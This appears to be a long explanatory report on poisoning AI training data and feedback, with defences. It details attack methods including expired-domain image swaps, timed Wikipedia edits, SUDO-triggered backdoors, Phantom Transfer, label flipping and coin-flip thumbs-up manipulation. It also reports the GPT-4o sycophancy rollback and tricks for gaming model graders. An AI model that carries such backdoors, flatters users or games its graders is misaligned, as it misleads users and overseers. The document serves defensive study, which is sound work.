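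When owners stop paying for a domain name, it expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner can put any picture at the old address, and the dataset will pair it with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets were usually easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because it had taken nearly a year to compile and some of its domains had expired in that time.

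The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied and counted requests, without serving any pictures, to find out whether people still downloaded the data. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the data. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

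After the researchers notified the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program, that checks the hashes and discards any picture that has changed. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no hashes when the researchers revised the paper.

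### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Someone who can control a page for only a few minutes can still poison a dataset by choosing the right minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on the snapshots that it publishes. At the time of the study, a program made the English snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a fairly steady speed. An attacker could estimate when it would reach article i:

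tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

t₀ is when the current snapshot starts, t₀′ is when the previous one started, and tᵢ′ is when the previous one reached the article. If the program took nine hours to reach an article last time, the attacker would aim to edit it a little less than nine hours after the next snapshot starts.

These predictions were usually correct to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers undo much vandalism faster than that, but about a third of reversions take more than an hour. Once a false edit is in a snapshot, correcting the live article doesn't remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, and between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and said that Wikipedia's blocks and limits on rapid editing would probably have stopped anyone from reaching these figures.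 Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper was published.

### Do 250 documents suffice?

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens would have to supply a billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the dataset.

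The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained a model three times for every combination, for 72 models in total.

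Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

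The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it acquired the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

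The researchers found a similar pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

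For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned to answer in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes. They fitted a formula to these results, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate in a dataset of 100,000 examples as in one of 1,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the data equally well, so the formula is more useful as a summary of their results than as a forecast.

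### What the experiment leaves open

A real language model goes through post-training before release, which may remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this for the German-speaking models by fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. For Pythia, the full simulation cut it almost to zero. But these examples directly targeted the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so well. The researchers also cite earlier work in which backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights.

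*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model take harmful actions as an agent. When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 0.2 per cent of prompts immediately after pretraining, and on 20 per cent after three stages of post-training. Testing before post-training would have missed most of the problem, presumably because the model couldn't yet work as an agent. At poisoning rates of 0.01 and 0.0005 per cent, the attack worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. The lower of these rates is three times the share that was enough to make Souly and colleagues' largest model produce gibberish. Each result comes from a single training run, but together they suggest that complex behaviour takes more poisoned data than simple behaviour such as producing gibberish.

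The fixed count has also held only partly in fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained models to answer a user called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor survived every amount of clean data they tried, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch (the group of examples the model processes before each weight update) contained less than one poisoned example on average. Qwen3-8B, trained with 100,000 clean examples, learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. That is several times the number GPT-3.5-turbo needed for a similar task, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every model and method.

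Attackers may also try to change a model's opinions rather than plant a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text planted in public discussions to make a model prefer one of two competing names. In a model with 65 million weights, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned and by 18.6 points at 0.1 per cent. About 40 per cent of the larger shift remained after fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. Less than 15 per cent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, so the larger models were safer on this measure.

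The two kinds of attack may scale differently because clean data counteracts them to different degrees. Hardly any clean documents contain the word SUDO in angle brackets, so clean data has almost no effect on what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. An attacker who wants to change a model's output about a well-known company has to outweigh all the other training data about that company, and a larger dataset contains more of it.

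The ratio of training data to model size may also matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model with P parameters, each of which learns from samples assigned to it at random. If the number of samples grows in proportion to P, most parameters never receive a poisoned sample and a few receive one. If samples vastly outnumber parameters, each parameter receives many clean and poisoned samples, and chance differences average out. The scaling rules differ between regimes. Souly and colleagues trained on between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, so their result may not hold for models trained at much higher ratios.

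### How good would a filter have to be?

Companies filter web text before training on it, and *AI Integrity* calculates how much this would help. It assumes that a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents, the attacker has to get 250 / (1 − r) of them collected for 250 to survive on average. The calculation uses a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in total.

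| Share of poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker needs | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. Using that average would raise the token figures by almost half but would not change the number of documents.

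Even an extraordinarily accurate filter lets through enough poison for an attack to work, as Banerjee and Aarne conclude. But a filter that forces an attacker to publish 250,000 documents instead of 250 is still worth having, because so many similar pages would be much easier to notice.

The calculation also assumes that a filter's mistakes are random. An attacker who finds one style of document that always passes needs only 250 documents in that style, even if the filter catches 99.9 per cent of other poison. Keeping the filter's details secret therefore has some value.

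The other difficulty is false alarms, which the calculation assumes never happen. If the filter wrongly rejected 1 per cent of clean text, the company would lose a trillion tokens. Even if the corpus contained 287.5 million poisoned tokens, only about one rejected token in 3,500 would be poisoned, so people couldn't usefully check the rejected text by hand.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model about 385 times the size of the largest one tested, which nobody has shown. Banerjee and Aarne say that Souly and colleagues' finding suggests a small number of samples can poison models of any size, though the largest model tested had only 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says more cautiously that the result makes such attacks more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier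 model to leak data. A company can reasonably plan for a bad case in which the number of documents needed stays the same as models grow, but the figures in the table aren't measurements.

### Training data written by other models

Many companies now train models partly on text generated by other models. Anyone who controls the generating model or its prompt can therefore also influence the model trained on its text.

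The influence can pass through text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design, in which the researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. Sometimes the student then shows a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

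In these experiments, subliminal learning required the teacher and student to come from the same original model. When researchers trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with adapters. If this is right, a company that adjusts all the weights is at less risk from subliminal learning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test the explanation on the GPT models.

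### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to realistic text and removed the need for related models. They had a teacher model answer the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, under a system prompt to write with a positive attitude towards one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). They also asked for short answers, which left little room for open praise. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which another model detected any favourable sentiment.

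The remaining answers look harmless. In the set designed to promote the United Kingdom, for example, a request to explain what an API is was answered with "A software intermediary." The researchers fine-tuned four models on the answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or similar subject. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

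The team then tried to remove the poison. In one defence, a model was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and then judged the examples. In another, a model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from Gemma-3, another company's model. For comparison, the first column of results shows the rate after the team removed a random tenth of the examples.

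| Target | Random removal | Judge that knew the attack | All answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples for any target, though similar filters caught every example of a cruder attack that used an obvious trigger word. The team also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, which no real defender would have. The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

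Rewriting cut the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini's mentions of Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent, which is more than the marginal reduction Draganov and colleagues describe. The strength of the attack also varied unpredictably. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96 per cent of the time but Catholicism only 12 per cent. Nobody has tested whether the method can teach anything more dangerous than a preference, or whether human reviewers would notice what the filters missed.

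The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The main experiments used sets that were entirely poisoned. Someone who posts a few hundred pages on the web can't control that much of a training set, but a supplier that sells a company a complete fine-tuning dataset can, and so can an employee who chooses the teacher's system prompt.

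The team also made a version of the attack in which hints of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism, using a dataset that was half clean. Questioning the trained models directly exposed the simpler attack but was much less reliable against this one. Because neither reading a dataset nor questioning the model reliably reveals the problem, the dataset's origin matters more.

### Locking down the stored copy

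Once outside data has arrived, a company can stop anyone from changing it unnoticed. *AI Integrity* recommends write-once storage, which lets people add files but not alter or delete them. An intruder who wants to poison a dataset after its review must add a new version, which people can see. The company should also recompute the hashes periodically and keep copies in separate places, to catch tampering with the storage system and recover from it. These measures also preserve any files that were already poisoned when they were stored. If the image-sharing site later finds a bad picture in its public dataset of violent images, it has to create a new version without the picture and retrain the classifier.

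Requiring a second person to approve every dataset change stops a lone employee, or an intruder with one stolen password, from adding a batch of poisoned examples. But Phantom Transfer shows that an approver can't rely on reading samples. It is more useful to ask who supplied the batch, which model wrote it and what instructions that model had. Banerjee and Aarne call for particular scrutiny of data from outside suppliers and suggest keeping a record of everyone who handles it. They acknowledge that methods for suppliers to prove the integrity of their data still need research.

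### Source records and logged changes

For each item from the web, the company should record the URL, the download time and a hash. Comparing that hash with one from the dataset's maintainer stops split-view poisoning, but only if the maintainer computed theirs before the item was poisoned.

Comparing hashes also discards many good pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes to a picture, would keep most of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

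A compromise that discards fewer pictures is to reject a changed picture only if its domain has also changed hands. Carlini and colleagues used this rule to look for real attacks. Among domains with more than ten pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, it flagged only three, all with innocent explanations. The rule would remove few of the image-sharing site's pictures, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying the domain.

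If another model wrote the text, the record should name that model. Banerjee and Aarne consider this critical against subliminal learning, because a company can then be wary of text from models related to the one it is training. Phantom Transfer also works between unrelated models, so the record should include the system prompt of the model that wrote the text and who set that prompt. A false record would defeat this control, so the control is most reliable when the company runs that model itself.

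Several programs usually change the data between download and training, for example by resizing pictures or removing duplicates. A log of these transformations should record the program's version and the data's hash before and after each step. An auditor can then rerun a suspicious step and check whether the resulting hash matches. The log can also show whether poisoned data came from the original source or was introduced during processing, and which models were trained on it, though it doesn't block an attack.

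### Keeping new content in quarantine

Delay is a good defence against bad edits that other people will soon correct. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during that day. By their figures, moderators undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot. Only corrections from trusted people should be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text.

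Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order. An attacker would then have to keep a false edit in place for most of the day to be confident that the snapshot would include it. If moderators took two and a half hours to find the edit and the snapshot took 24 hours, the snapshot would miss the edit about nine times in ten.

A company that collects its own pages could apply the same principle by downloading each one twice, a few weeks apart, and excluding any text that had disappeared. Its data would then always be a few weeks old. The web as a whole has no trusted moderator to remove poisoned text during the wait, and someone who owns a domain can leave the poison up for as long as necessary. Quarantine also doesn't stop subtle edits that moderators accept, or edits to articles that few people watch.

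### Protecting the filters

An attacker who can't get poisoned data past a filter may attack the filter instead. According to *AI Integrity*, the attacker can replace the filter with a less accurate one or interfere with its development, for instance by poisoning the examples it learns from. Both attacks change a stored asset, so each update needs a second approver and a permanent record, as with weights and code.

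Keeping the filter secret helps prevent outsiders from testing their documents against a copy until some get through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work, so that the team that detects spam doesn't know how another team looks for hidden messages. They concede that this slows people down and may produce worse filters. It also gives a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system.

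The company can check that a filter still works by planting samples it knows to be malicious and seeing whether the filter catches them, but it has to plant enough of them. Suppose somebody replaces a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison with one that catches 99 per cent, which lets through ten times as much. The weaker filter would still catch all of 100 planted samples about 37 per cent of the time, so a perfect score would mean little. With 1,000 samples, it would miss about ten on average, against one for the original, and the company would almost certainly notice.

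The pipeline should tag the planted samples separately and remove them all after the test, so that any the filter misses don't end up in the training data. People who can change the filter shouldn't know which samples are planted, or they could make it catch those and little else. Even then, someone could alter the filter to let through any document that contains a particular phrase. It would still catch planted samples without the phrase, just as a backdoored model passes tests that don't include its trigger.

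## Who controls the labels and feedback a model learns from?

An attacker who can't get a bad picture past a filter may still be able to change the label on a good one, an attack called label flipping. Suppose someone at the image-sharing site relabels a photograph of an animal-welfare march as violent. The photograph is genuine, its hash matches the original and its source record is accurate, so a filter that examines the picture finds nothing wrong. If the labels are in a separate file, checking a signed list of the image files won't reveal the change either.

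Labels therefore need their own integrity requirement, which should include keeping each person's original answer as well as the final label. If three people label a picture and the database stores only the majority answer, nobody can later identify a labeller who disagreed suspiciously often.

### Who writes labels?

A classifier's label is usually a category, such as "violent". Developers of chatbots often use comparisons instead, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. With a newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

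| Who | What they supply | Access to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Categories, comparisons, corrections to other people's labels | Direct, often to the whole database |
| Contractors | Categories and comparisons, sometimes the requests too | Direct, usually only to their own batch |
| Users | Reports, star ratings, thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Indirect; the company's software decides what a rating does |
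| Models acting as graders | Scores and preferences | Direct, through an automated account |
| Outside training platforms | Computing power and software | Direct, to every label the customer uploads |

The last row is easy to overlook. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* describes an attack from 2025 in which a dishonest platform finds the comparisons on one topic and reverses some or all of them before training the reward model. The customer's copy of the dataset is unchanged, so checking it doesn't reveal the attack. The customer would need proof of which data the platform used, such as a hardware attestation that includes the dataset's hash.

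Users have the least access but are the hardest to vet. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that feedback datasets typically come from users "in the wild", and that a poisoned dataset could lead a reward model to favour particular demographic groups, political entities or unscientific views.

Anyone who can change a grading model's weights or prompt can change every label it writes. The people or models whose work it grades can also influence its scores. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tuning a system prompt so that one model's answers get higher scores from another. It also lists cruder tricks, including padding an answer with redundant sentences, inventing a book citation and claiming that some percentage of people would give the answer top marks. A company that uses a model grader should have people regrade a random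 sample of the answers it has scored.

### Early cases

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016 and deactivated it within 24 hours because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and, according to BBC's *Tay*, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* counts this as data poisoning because Tay learned from its users. But Neowin reports that some of the hateful posts came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat what they had said. Repeating text doesn't require any learning, so Tay is weaker evidence for poisoning than its reputation suggests.

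An alleged case from 2015 is closer to label flipping. According to *Security and Privacy*, an anti-virus company that collected virus files through a web portal accused a competitor of uploading harmless files as viruses, to make the company's product raise false alarms and annoy its customers. The files themselves could be ordinary, because only the claim that they were viruses had to be false.

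Spam filters that learn from a "not spam" button have a similar weakness. A spammer with many accounts can send himself messages and mark them as "not spam", and the filter may then let others like them through.

The chapter also mentions review bombing, in which a group, or one person with many accounts, gives a product bad ratings for political reasons. This happened to the television series *The Rings of Power* in 2022 over its diverse cast. Some of those raters may have sincerely disliked the casting, so a company that wants to discard their ratings has to decide what a rating should measure.

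### Poisoned comparisons

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

If y scores 2 points more than z, the probability that y is preferred to z is 88 per cent. Each comparison in the training data widens the gap in favour of the winner, so a flipped label pushes the scores the wrong way.

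In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious labeller who writes harmful requests, ends each with the secret word SUDO and picks the more harmful answer. They simulated this by altering a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Altering 212 of them (0.5 per cent) was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion weights. When SUDO was present, the model preferred the safer answer in 43 per cent of pairs, down from 73 per cent. Without SUDO, its accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent, even when the researchers altered a tenth of the data.

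Corrupting the finished chatbot took about ten times as many altered comparisons as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared only when the researchers altered about 5 per cent of the data, both in chatbots with 7 billion weights and in those with 13 billion. Altering 3 per cent was enough if they doubled the length of the final training stage or poisoned only requests about murder, though the backdoor trained on murder requests had limited effect on other topics. The attacker can mislabel answers while the company collects comparisons, but the reward model scores the answers in the final stage.

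Rando and Tramèr suspected that 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the company reused the labellers' requests in the final stage. Checking the labels would make the attack harder, but training automatically on feedback from millions of strangers might make it easier.

A search for odd words might find SUDO. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied a labeller who can't alter any text and can only choose the winner. They started from an existing attack that flips 5 per cent of the labels to make a chatbot write longer answers, then looked for a cheaper set of flips with the same effect:

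minimise ‖ζ‖, subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

Here θ_O stands for the honest labels, θ_A for the original attack's labels and ζ for the change that needs fewer flips. Each column of Φ records how the two answers in one comparison differ in the features the reward model uses. If there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of flips have the same total effect, and the attacker can choose the smallest.

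The method needed 20 to 30 per cent fewer flips on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and 8 to 13 per cent fewer on one of 73,907. It didn't reduce the number on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which was too small. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. In the case with the largest reduction, the chatbot's answers were 27 per cent longer than normal, compared with 55 per cent under the original attack. That attack still needed about 5,600 flips, which is a lot for one contractor but not for a labelling company.

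Attackers can also choose which labels to corrupt by subject. *SAFER* (2025) identified safety-related features in a reward model and used them to decide which labels to flip, at rates from 0.5 to 5 per cent. This made the model worse at judging safety, but at some of those rates it judged ordinary chat about as well as before.

### A share of the labels or a fixed number?

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum number of flips for a simplified kind of model trained with DPO. At each step, training moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient, a sum of contributions from all the comparisons. Flipping one label changes this sum by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. To make training settle on the behaviour he wants, the attacker has to cancel the honest gradient g at that point:

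number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

If ‖g‖ is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker must flip at least 500 labels, and possibly many more. Since g is a sum over the dataset, doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles this minimum. The share of labels an attacker controls therefore matters more than their number if he wants to change the model's general behaviour.

An attacker can backdoor a model during pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean data there is, because clean data rarely contains the backdoor's trigger. Similarly, a fixed number of malicious ratings may be enough to change a model's answers about an obscure subject, because few honest users rate those answers.

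### Changing a chatbot with thumbs-up ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could change a chatbot for everyone through ratings alone. Such a user can't write the chatbot's answers, so the attack gets the chatbot to produce the false statement itself:

1. The user asks the chatbot to flip a coin. On heads it should say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that a wag is not a recognised species. (The researchers invented the wag.)
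2. The user gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.
3. The company trains the next version on these ratings, along with everyone else's.

The coin matters because a rating changes the chatbot little if the chatbot was already certain to give that answer. Adding "What is a Wag?" to the end of the request strengthened the attack.

The main experiments used an open model with 7 billion weights and 2,000 training examples, 200 of which were malicious. The researchers tested the trained model with questions that offered two answers and with open-ended questions.

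| False behaviour | Chosen from two answers | Given in reply to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wags exist | 65%, up from 5% | The model went back to its original answer |
| Fake financial news | 81%, against 34% without poisoning | The model went back to its original answer |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

Fewer malicious ratings could be enough when the model only had to choose between two answers. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary examples, it still chose the fake news 73 per cent of the time. But people usually ask chatbots open questions, and in a preliminary test of those, the false answer appeared only 16 per cent of the time, even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000. The insecure code is more worrying, perhaps because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

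The main results came from KTO, a training method that uses ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their figures for it are only 11 per cent on two-answer questions and 5 per cent on open ones. They couldn't test the safeguards of commercial chatbots. One safeguard is to exclude ratings from training when the user dictated the wording of the answer, as the coin-flip request does. Without a rule like this, one determined person could submit 200 such ratings in a day or two.

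### When the ratings are honest

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It added in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the 25 April update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

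The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. Willison (2025) quotes its view that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The fuller quotation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* adds that this signal had been holding sycophancy in check.

This did not require an attack. Users presumably gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, and many people like praise. OpenAI's own staff decided to train on those ratings. A rule that excluded only dishonest raters would not have prevented it.

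Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on such a test. Futurism says the company also ignored expert testers who had reported problems with the model's behaviour.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky and understood this to be the first time OpenAI had used it as an additional reward. But in its first statement, OpenAI said it already used such ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear what was new. The weight a company gives to each kind of feedback affects every answer the model learns to write, so a change to that weight needs an approver and a record, like a change to the rule that turns reports into labels on the image-sharing site.

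### Several reports about one picture

Suppose several accounts on the image-sharing site report the same picture as violent. The site could label the picture in one of three ways:

- **Simple count:** the software labels the picture violent once five accounts have reported it.
- **Weighted reports:** each account's report counts for (u + 1) / (c + 10), where c is the number of its earlier reports that moderators have checked and u is the number they upheld. The software labels the picture violent if the total reaches 1.5.
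- **Independent review:** a moderator who can't see who reported the picture, or how many people did, decides on the label.

A new account's report counts for 0.1. If moderators have checked 20 of an account's reports and upheld 18, its next report counts for 19/30, or about 0.63. If they upheld only 2, it counts for 0.1.

| Situation | Simple count | Weighted reports | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
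| Six new accounts report a harmless picture of an animal-welfare march | Violent (wrong) | Total 0.6, not accepted (right) | Probably right |
| Three users with good records report a picture of a beating | Not accepted (wrong) | Total 1.9, violent (right) | Probably right |
| Six attackers with good records report the march | Violent (wrong) | Total 3.8, violent (wrong) | Probably right |
| Six members of a minority report a mocking re-enactment of a massacre; moderators upheld 2 of each user's last 20 reports | Violent (right) | Total 0.6, not accepted (wrong) | Depends on what the moderator knows |

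Weighting reports by each user's record stops a crowd of new accounts, but a patient attacker can earn a good record by first reporting obviously violent pictures. Weighting can also reduce the influence of honest users. Moderators who don't recognise the massacre may see only people lying in a field, and they may have rejected similar reports for the same reason. Each rejection reduces the weight of those users' next reports, which makes the system more likely to repeat the moderators' mistake.

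Independent review does best in the table but takes the most work. If people report 10,000 pictures a day and a moderator needs 30 seconds for each, the site needs more than ten moderators working eight-hour days. It could instead use the weighted total to decide which pictures moderators see first, and train only on labels that a moderator has confirmed. The site should also send a random sample of low-scoring reports to review, so that users with poor records can improve them. A picture whose reports the site doesn't accept should stay out of the training data until somebody reviews it, because labelling it harmless would create a false label if the reports were right.

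### Controls on labels and their costs

Having several people label each item makes it harder for any one of them to decide the answer. If one labeller in 20 is dishonest and the company assigns people to panels of three at random, fewer than one panel in a hundred will have a dishonest majority. But a single attacker can still get a wrong answer accepted when honest labellers make mistakes. If honest labellers choose wrongly a quarter of the time on difficult comparisons, an attacker on a panel of three will succeed 44 per cent of the time, while an honest panel will choose the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time. Using three labellers also triples the work, and a majority can outvote the only person who understands a dialect or a local symbol. The company can send such disagreements to someone with the relevant knowledge instead of counting votes.

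Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the request and another rank the answers. This is separation of duties applied to labelling. An attacker could still put SUDO in a request, but an honest colleague would usually choose the safe answer. This separation wouldn't stop a labeller who only flips comparisons that other people wrote.

Known-answer checks are items whose correct label the company already knows, mixed into a labeller's ordinary work. A labeller who flips one label in 20 at random will get about five extra answers wrong in 100 checks. A labeller who flips only pictures of animal-welfare protests is harder to catch. If one check in 200 shows such a protest, that labeller has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 checks. The checks should therefore include more items on subjects that an attacker might care about. Known-answer checks also penalise labellers who honestly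 disagree with the company's experts, so the company should use clear cases and let labellers challenge the official answer.

Limiting how many ratings count from each account makes attacks through ratings harder. If the company counted at most five ratings per account in each training run, the 200 malicious ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would require 40 accounts. Opening 40 accounts is easy unless the company verifies users. *Security and Privacy* mentions asking for a phone number or passport, but either is inconvenient and may deter people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A strict limit also hurts a small community more than a large one, because its few members may have to make many reports. The site could send reports over the limit to a moderator instead of discarding them.

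Before releasing a new model, the company can test it against labels that are kept out of training and that the ordinary labellers can't edit. Separate staff should write these labels without relying on the same user ratings, or the test will share the bias of the training data. The company should also report the results by subject. If 25 of 5,000 test pictures show animal-welfare protests, a classifier that gets all 25 wrong loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

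Held-out test labels can be wrong too. If the people who wrote them didn't recognise the re-enacted massacre, a classifier would appear less accurate after learning about it from honest reports. Someone must therefore be able to correct these labels, with a second person's approval and a record of the old label.

A company can also reduce the effect of flipped labels without finding out who flipped them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates how much flipping each comparison's label could affect training. The result depends only on how much the two answers differ, so it is the same for honest and flipped labels. If the company expects at most K flips, it removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. A gentler version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

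With 100,000 comparisons and a K of 5,000, the company would discard 5,000 comparisons even if every label were honest. Any flipped labels among the other 95,000 would remain, though each would have a smaller effect than the worst flip the company removed. The method works best against attackers who choose the most influential comparisons. The guarantees cover simplified models, and the researchers have run only preliminary tests on more complex but still small models. A company that tries the method should check whose comparisons it removes, since people with unusual requests may supply many of the pairs whose answers differ most.

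## What restrains the people and AI agents who are authorised to make changes?

Limits on reports and ratings protect the image-sharing site from untrusted users. The engineers who set those limits can also change them, so a single engineer could do more harm than many users.

An access list determines whether an account may perform a given operation on a given asset. It allows a developer on the moderation-model team to add a batch of labelled pictures whether the batch improves the classifier or teaches it to delete one group's posts, and the log entry is the same in both cases.

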